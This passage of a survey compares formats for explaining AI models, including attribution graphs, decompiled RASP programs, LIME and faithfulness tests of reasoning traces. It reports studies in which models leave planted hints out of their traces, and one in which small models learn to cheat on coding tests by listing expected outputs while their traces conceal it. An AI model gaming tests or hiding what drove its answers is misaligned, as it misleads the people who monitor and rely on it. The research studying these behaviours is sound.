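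Each feature in the graph is a weighted sum with a threshold, so the argument about the odd rule applies to it too. Suppose a feature took two digits as input and was active whenever they added up to 5, as in 1+4 and 2+3. The pairs 1+3 and 2+4 use the same digits, so their scores add up to the same total, and the feature would also have to be active for at least one of them. A single feature therefore can't recognise a sum of 5 directly from the digits. The graph for 36+59 shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses intermediate features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which later features combine into the answer.

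Researchers can test such a graph's predictions by changing the strength of a feature. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The graph was a good guide to which part of the answer would change, but not to the exact number.

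The graph's main omission is attention. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly continued with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, and almost nothing from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mattered mainly by directing the model's attention. A reader could easily be wrong to conclude from the missing arrow that the word had no influence.

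Attribution graphs also start out far too large to read. Around a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential nodes typically cuts a graph to a tenth of its nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. *CodeCircuit* (2026) capped its graphs at 8,192 features and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

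To make the neat diagrams in publications, people then group similar features and label each group. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered. None of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. Until such techniques are reliable, readers of the finished diagram rely on someone's judgement about which differences between features don't matter.

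Finally, each graph covers one prompt. The graph for 36+59 doesn't show what the model does with 36+58, although a reader might reasonably guess. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find general rules by looking at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does.

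### Programs

A program can express a procedure that covers many inputs. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A RASP program can select positions in a text, gather information from them and transform the result at each position.

Researchers first used RASP in the opposite direction, writing a program and compiling it into a transformer that carries it out, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Writing the programs by hand is difficult, so in 2023 Friedman, Wettig and Chen developed Transformer Programs, which are networks whose weights can take only values that correspond to a valid program. After training such a network, researchers can read off its program. The explanation is exact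 by design, but the method works only for models built this way.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from small transformers that had been trained in the ordinary way. They rewrote the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. Then they removed whatever they could without changing the model's answers much, and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "equals" or "comes just before". They accepted the program if it gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

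One model finds the most frequent character in a string. The full program for a four-layer version had 16,201,616 lines, and the pruned one had three. The pruned program calculates each character's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and outputs the character with the highest score. For "abacab", the shares are 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c, so the answer is a. The program for a one-layer model of the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three. Both networks had apparently learned the same method, which would have been hard to see from their weights.

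Another program describes a model that reads nested brackets up to four deep. It subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. A new bracket can open if the difference is less than four, one can close if it is more than zero, and the string can end if it is zero. The program applies to strings of different lengths, whereas an attribution graph would describe only one string.

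The method worked mainly on models that had learned a general procedure. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they obtained models that still worked on the longer strings, and they could recover programs from those models. They also tested formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets or letters in alphabetical order. Models worked on longer strings in fourteen of these languages, and the method recovered programs for nine of those fourteen. No model that failed on longer strings yielded a short program. Huang and colleagues suggest that those models rely on tangled rules of thumb, in which case there may be no short program to find.

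Counting lines can make a program seem simpler than it is, because a single line can contain a large table of numbers or an arbitrary function. The program for sorting a list of integers includes a table that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and readers have to study it as a coloured grid. One program for copying text uses a variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three symbols. With 26 letters, that variable would have 17,576 entries.

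Nobody has done this for a large language model. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. But language models do contain a mechanism much like one of the recovered programs. It copies text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came next. Short programs might therefore describe some parts of a large model and be useless for others.

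### Brevity and vagueness

No program could state briefly that a model refuses rude requests, because the programmer would have to define rudeness, probably by including another trained model. A sentence can use the word "rude" because readers already have the concept. Much of what prose can express depends on what readers know, so new words add to it only once people have learned them.

The cost is that a sentence can have several meanings. Take "A stable job helps", said of one of the 256 possible models with three yes/no inputs. Here are three reasonable readings:

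| Reading | Models that fit | At-least-two rule | Odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job sometimes turns a refusal into an approval. | 175 of 256 | true | true |
| Applicants with a job are approved more often overall. | 93 of 256 | true | false |
| A job never hurts and sometimes helps. | 65 of 256 | true | false |

Someone who explained the odd rule with this sentence could defend it whatever the tests showed. If a critic found an applicant who lost the loan by getting a job, the explainer could say they meant the first reading. "Approve if J + H + P ≥ 2" can't be reinterpreted this way. It fits exactly one of the 256 models, so one wrong decision would refute it.

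Prose can be as exact as a formula, and more people can read it. "The model approves applicants who meet at least two of the three conditions" is one example. But undefined terms are easier to miss in prose, because the sentence still reads smoothly, whereas a computer will reject a program that contains one. For example, a natural language autoencoder can describe an activation as being about "formal historical style", and readers may not notice that they have no agreed way to test this.

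Exact formats can also be vague, because people need labels to read them. The arrows in an attribution graph have precise weights, but the nodes have names like "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues put in that group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They included it because it was relevant to this prompt. Readers can look up what each feature responds to in the interactive version of the graph, but a printed diagram gives them only the label. A program that defined a variable called "creditworthy" would have the same weakness if readers trusted the name without reading the definition.

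This suggests combining formats. The bank could give an applicant the sentence about meeting two of three conditions and give its auditors the formula, and the auditors could check that the two agree on all eight cases. For a language model, a researcher could use prose to propose what a feature or a line of code does and the exact object to test it. The formats compare as follows:

| Format | What it can state | Typical length | Precision | What the reader must learn |
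|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Almost anything readers have concepts for | A sentence to a few paragraphs | Varies, and often allows several readings | Only unfamiliar terms |
| Weighted sum | Rules in which each input always counts by the same amount | One number per input, plus a threshold | Exact | Simple arithmetic |
| Decision tree | Any rule for yes/no inputs | A few leaves, or up to 2<sup>n</sup> for n inputs | Exact | How to follow branches |
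| Rule list | Any rule for yes/no inputs | A few rules, or hundreds for ten inputs | Exact | That order can matter |
| FOIL query | Questions about inputs and outputs, without counting | A few lines | Exact | Formal logic |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Which features are active in an activation, and how strongly | A list per activation, from a dictionary of up to millions | Exact strengths, vague labels | What each feature responds to |
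| Attribution graph | How features affected each other on one prompt, apart from attention | Hundreds of nodes after pruning, fewer after grouping by hand | Exact weights, vague labels | What the features, arrows and gaps mean |
| RASP program | A procedure for inputs of different lengths | A few lines for some small models, millions before pruning | Exact, but a line can hide a large table | The operations, and how to read the tables |

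## Comparing formats on fidelity

A precise explanation can still be wrong. "Approve if J + H + P ≥ 2" has only one meaning, but if the bank's model follows the odd rule, the formula matches the model's decision on only two of the eight possible applications. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation against the model it describes. They have several ways to do this, each comparing the explanation with something different.

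### Agreement with the model's outputs

The simplest test treats an explanation as a small model that makes its own predictions:

agreement = inputs on which the explanation and the model agree / inputs tested

The best weighted sum for the odd rule scores 6/8, or 0.75.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that in the bank's records, the applicants from listed postcodes are the ones with high debts. The rule "Decline applicants with high debts" then agrees with the postcode model on every record. The two differ only for applicants with low debts from a listed postcode or high debts from elsewhere, and the records contain neither.

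Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built this test into the search for an explanation. Their method, LIME, explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as an email with some words removed, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a simple explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g matches the model:

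L = Σ<sub>z</sub> π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original input.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the best explanation naming one item has a loss L of 0.10, and the best one naming two has a loss of 0.03. If each item adds 0.05 to the penalty, the totals are 0.15 and 0.13, so the longer explanation is chosen. If each item adds 0.10, the totals are 0.20 and 0.23, so the shorter one is chosen even though it is less accurate. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit of K words, with an infinite penalty for exceeding it and no penalty otherwise.

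One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one decision listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it agreed with the model and so revealed that the model had classified the message for a bad reason.

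An explanation's format limits how closely it can match the model. LIME explains images by which patches are present, so it can't explain why a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fidelity of several formats and choosing the best one for each case, but left this for later work. Such a comparison would at least be consistent, since every format would have to match the same outputs on the same altered copies of the input.

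### Accurate on average, wrong in the cases it names

An explanation can match a model well across many similar inputs and still fail on the ones its reader cares about most. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who study probabilistic linear explanations, therefore separate two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average error over all the altered copies. Relevance error covers only the copies that match the original on the items the explanation names:

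relevance error = P(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z matches x on the named items)

where x is the original input and z is a copy. In one of their examples, a model approves an applicant, and the explanation names an income of at least 65,000 and a low ratio of debt to income. If the model declines 2% of the similar applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

Suppose another explanation correctly predicts the model's decision for 92 of 100 similar applications, a fidelity error of 0.08. Ten of the 100 match the applicant on the items the explanation names, and the model declines six of those ten, a relevance error of 0.6. The bank would tell the applicant that she got the loan because of her income and debts, although the model declines most people with the same income and debts.

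Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with their own method on 16 datasets. They explained ten outputs of a small neural network for each dataset, using five weighted items per explanation. (A copy counts as a match here if the weighted sum gives it the same score as the original.) Lower numbers are better in this selection of results:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, new method | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, new method |
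|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Adult (income) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Postoperative (patients) | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.069 |

LIME had lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets but higher relevance error on 15. Anyone choosing between the two methods by average agreement would nearly always have picked the one that did worse on the cases it identified.

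The reason is that LIME's weighted sum doesn't have to reproduce the output it is explaining. It missed that output by some amount in all 160 tasks. The new method requires an exact match on the original input, which Koriche and colleagues call anchoring, and this limits the relevance error:

relevance error ≤ fidelity error / share of copies that match

With five named items and the settings in the table, at least 21% of the copies match, so the relevance error is at most about 4.8 times the fidelity error. LIME has no such limit, and on one dataset its relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error. More data didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the number of copies, their method did better with 100 copies than LIME did with 100,000.

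Ten outputs per dataset is a small sample, and the relevance errors varied a lot between outputs, so the consistent direction of the results matters more than any single row. The copies also change each item independently, which can produce combinations that no real applicant would have.

### Deleting or keeping the named parts

Another test removes what an explanation names and checks whether the model still needs it. ERASER, the collection of datasets with human highlights, includes two scores of this kind. If p is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

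comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the named parts)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(named parts alone)

The classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains the word "asleep" might have a confidence of 0.95. If deleting "asleep" lowers this to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55, which is good because higher is better. If the confidence is 0.93 when the input is only "asleep", sufficiency is 0.02, which is also good because lower is better for this score.

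These tests can mislead when a model has more than one adequate reason. If either "asleep" or "dog house" were enough for the classifier, deleting one would not change its output, and an explanation that correctly named it would score zero. Deletion also creates unusual inputs. A bank's model might decline any form with a blank postcode, so a drop in confidence after deleting the postcode could be caused by the blank itself. Relevance error avoids blanks by letting the other items vary, but the result then depends on how they vary.

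Both scores also favour long explanations. An explanation that names the whole input gets a perfect sufficiency score because nothing is missing. Koriche and colleagues point out the same problem with Anchors, a method that adds conditions to a rule until the rule is reliable enough. A rule that includes every detail of the input is useless, even though it is always reliable.

The equivalent test for reasoning traces is to alter a step, as Lanham and colleagues did by adding mistakes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of test but distinguishes fidelity from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. If a model writes that 12 + 8 is 21 and uses 21 in the rest of its calculation, its trace has fidelity but isn't valid.

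### Changing the internal state

Some explanations describe what happens inside the model, such as a feature that represents the applicant's postcode. Researchers can test them by changing that part of the model's state. A random change might also affect the output, so the test needs a comparison:

net effect = change in output after the described intervention − change after a random one of the same size

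Suppose that suppressing the postcode feature raises the probability of approval from 0.10 to 0.70, while suppressing a random feature of similar strength raises it to 0.15. The net effect is 0.60 − 0.05, or 0.55.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, then translated parts of the models' activations into the nearest words. Words from the hint, such as "professor", turned up near the word "answer" and at the start of numbered steps, even in traces that never mentioned the hint. Only an intervention can show whether the models were using the hint at those points or the information was present without any effect.

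Interventions can also be hard to interpret. A strong intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach on ordinary inputs. A model may also have a backup route that takes over when researchers suppress the main one, so a small effect doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant. And a result can match a prediction only in part, as when suppressing a feature in the addition graph changed the expected digit, but not to the expected value.

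### Planting a hint

For reasoning traces, the most common fidelity test is the planted hint, which the REMUL study also used. When a model switches to a wrong answer that the hint suggested, researchers count the answer as influenced and calculate

admission rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. One hint credited the wrong answer to a professor, another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and a third claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. After 41,832 runs, Young had 10,276 influenced answers from the five kinds of hint that used text. (The sixth only reordered the options.)

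Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. A second grading system searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an admission. It sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

| Model | Admission rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Admission rate, second system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
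| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Claude ranked Qwen3.5 seventh of the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B third, while the other system ranked them first and ninth. Much of this disagreement may come from traces that mention a hint without obviously relying on it. For the professor hint, Claude found admissions in 53.9% of influenced answers, and the other system found them in 97.3%.

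Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. By Claude's judgement, models acknowledged the supposed earlier conversation 35.5% of the time and the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time. The wording may also matter. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues reported an admission rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, about half of Young's figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the grading differed, and the model version may have too. These rates are therefore hard to interpret as a fixed property of a model, and newer models could behave differently.

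Young asked each question once without a hint. Some models might have changed their answers on a second attempt even without one, so a few of the "influenced" answers may be due to chance.

### Omissions and false traces

If a hint changed an answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause, but its other statements may still be accurate. Suppose a model chooses option B after working through three facts about chemistry, but would have chosen another option without a hint. The three facts may still have affected the answer as the trace suggests. The trace is false only if it also contains a claim that the model didn't use the hint, or that the facts alone determined the answer.

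Zaman and Srivastava tested this by applying other tests to traces that had failed the hint test. They used three small models and three sets of questions. For every model and question set, at least 80% of the traces behind influenced answers didn't mention the hint. Replacing these traces with three dots changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In another test, the researchers trained a model to forget a single step and then had it answer the question without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that didn't mention the hint and were testable this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

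They also checked whether a model that omits a hint once will mention it in another attempt. If n attempts follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If four of 16 attempts mention the hint, this is 25% for one attempt and about 73% for four. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or in visual marks beside the right answers, extra attempts made little difference. Some silence therefore looks like ordinary selectiveness, and some doesn't. A reader with only one trace still has no way to know what another attempt would have mentioned.

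The most informative of their tests splits a hint's effect in two. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer for question x and trace c. A subscript h marks the version of the question that contains the hint, or the trace that the model wrote after seeing it:

direct effect = p(x<sub>h</sub>, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c<sub>h</sub>) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability starts at 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but keeping the trace written with the hint present gives 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In this example, most of the hint's influence passed through the trace, even though the trace never mentioned the hint.

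All three small models showed an indirect effect of the professor hint on every set of questions. When metadata stated the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger. A model checked whether traces mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. However, the replacement and forgetting tests gave similar results when the researchers kept only traces that contained no words from the hint.

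These results show that a trace can contribute to the answer even when it omits something else that influenced it, but the omission can still be harmful. In the religion experiment, the loan officer's reasoning about debt may well have led to its decisions, while the applicant's religion affected how severely it judged the debt. A trace like this could pass every test that alters its steps and still omit the influence of religion, which is what an applicant most needs to know about.

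### Following information through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that don't need a planted hint. Information can pass from the prompt, P, to the answer, A, through the reasoning trace, C, or it can bypass the trace. They want a trace to have three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer for someone who has read only the trace. With four options, it is 2 bits if they all still seem equally likely and 0 if the trace settles the matter.
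- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to 0. Once someone knows the trace, the prompt tells them nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

("Sufficiency" here refers to a trace, not to highlighted words as in ERASER.)

A trace can have one property without the others. It might state the right answer clearly, and so be sufficient, although the model took the answer straight from the prompt. Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate model that reads the trace. For the other two, one method blocks the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it answers, and measures how much its answer probabilities shift. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token, g<sub>t</sub>, and finds the share that belongs to the prompt or the trace:

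prompt share = Σ<sub>t in P</sub> g<sub>t</sub> / Σ<sub>all t</sub> g<sub>t</sub>

trace share = Σ<sub>t in C</sub> g<sub>t</sub> / Σ<sub>all t</sub> g<sub>t</sub>

If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer itself, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the trace's share is 0.6. A low prompt share and a high trace share suggest that the answer depends mainly on the trace.

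To check these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four LLM judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as expected. The necessity measure that blocked access to the trace incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

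A check on only two models is weak validation. It also uses hint admissions as the standard, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. Because the shares add up sensitivities over tokens, a longer trace may get a larger share just by having more tokens.

The definitions also miss one kind of omission. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the model then answers B because of that argument. The trace determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the trace would change the answer, so the trace has all three properties even though it doesn't mention the hint. The measures are better at detecting information that bypasses a trace than information that shaped it.

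Jia and colleagues also used the idea in training. In one experiment, small Gemma models repaired faulty code and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs, and after ordinary training their traces almost never showed this. When only the trace's tokens could directly drive the weight updates, the models still cheated, but their traces showed it much more often. In a maths experiment, a Qwen model trained this way followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but when it did, roughly 90% of its traces contained the hinted value. This helps anyone monitoring the traces, even if they doubt the measures.

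### Why the scores can't be ranked

It is tempting to put the scores for different formats in one column and pick the highest. But they measure agreement with different things:

| Score | What the explanation has to match | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a weighted sum or program | Outputs on the chosen inputs | How the model produced them |
| Comprehensiveness of highlighted words | Loss of confidence after deletion | How the model used the words |
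| Net effect of a feature in a circuit graph | Output after an internal change | Whether the feature's label is right |
| FVE of an NLA description | One activation | Whether each sentence is true |
| Admission rate of reasoning traces | One planted cause | All the other causes |

If a program agrees with a model on 90% of inputs, an NLA has an FVE of 0.7, and a model acknowledges 80% of hints, we can't tell from these scores which explanation is the most accurate. Improving one score can leave the others unchanged. For example, an NLA that began with deliberate falsehoods reached almost the same FVE as an ordinary one.

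Even two agreement scores may not be comparable. If a bank's model declines 95% of applications, the explanation "it always declines" scores 95%. A score of 95% would be impressive for a model that declines half of them.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would hold everything constant except the format. Researchers could take one language model that assesses loans and explain the same decisions with a paragraph, a rule list, a program and a circuit graph. The test might run as follows:

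1. Whoever produces the explanations doesn't know which changes the test will include.
2. Researchers cut every explanation to the same length. Word counts don't work for a graph, so they could allow three minutes of reading for each format, after equal practice.
3. They assign similar readers to the formats at random. One comparison group gets no explanation, and another gets an explanation of a different application.
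4. They make the same changes for every format. Some alter the application, such as its postcode, and others suppress a feature inside the model.
5. Readers predict each new decision. The score is the improvement over readers who had no explanation, with separate results for changes to things the explanation names.

The internal changes matter because a test with only new applications would favour formats that describe inputs and outputs. In a hypothetical test, readers of the rule list might correctly predict 85 of 100 decisions after changes to the application but only 50 after internal changes, while readers of the graph predict 65 and 80. The rule list would then suit an applicant better and the graph would suit an engineer better, but an overall average would not show this.

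Researchers could separate fidelity from ease of reading by adding a group with unlimited time and having a computer run the rules and programs directly.

A harder problem is that an explanation's fidelity depends on the method that produced it as well as on its format. LIME and the method of Koriche and colleagues both produce weighted sums with five items, yet their relevance errors differed by a factor of six on the credit data. If a paragraph were more faithful than a program, the reason might be that the paragraph's author had found out more about the model. Researchers would need to test several methods for each format or rewrite one well-tested account of the model in every format. Rewriting one account isolates the effect of format, but it can't show which format makes accurate explanations easier to find.

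### How close existing studies come

No study appears to meet all these conditions across prose, programs and circuit graphs. The nearest is *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares two kinds of explanation that start from different information. One describes in sentences the parts of the input that mattered most, and the other is the model's own account of its reasons. Readers of both predict the model's answers to changed questions. The study found that the format and level of detail affected how well the explanations supported these predictions. Because both kinds are in ordinary language, the same reader can take the same test with either, but it also means the study compares only kinds of prose. Turning a graph into sentences to test it in the same way might lose the connections that made it useful.

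*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares three types of explanation based on parts of the input, using the same model and data for each. It measures simulatability and complexity for the older models BERT and BART on language inference and fact-checking. Its reference points for complexity use the same number of scores as the explanations they are compared with, which is a step towards controlling for length. It doesn't test explanations of internal states.

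Two studies of activations meet other parts of the design. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools with the same strong reader and the same changed prompts, but all three tools produced text. The hidden-motive audit compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders on one model, but the auditors were searching for a hidden motive and could investigate as they liked, so the audit did not control how much they read.

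The small transformers that Huang and colleagues turned into programs would be a good place to start comparing formats. For the model that finds the most frequent character in a string, researchers already have a three-line program whose answers closely match the model's. They could also write the procedure as a paragraph and draw it as a graph, then put the same error in all three versions to see in which ones readers notice it.
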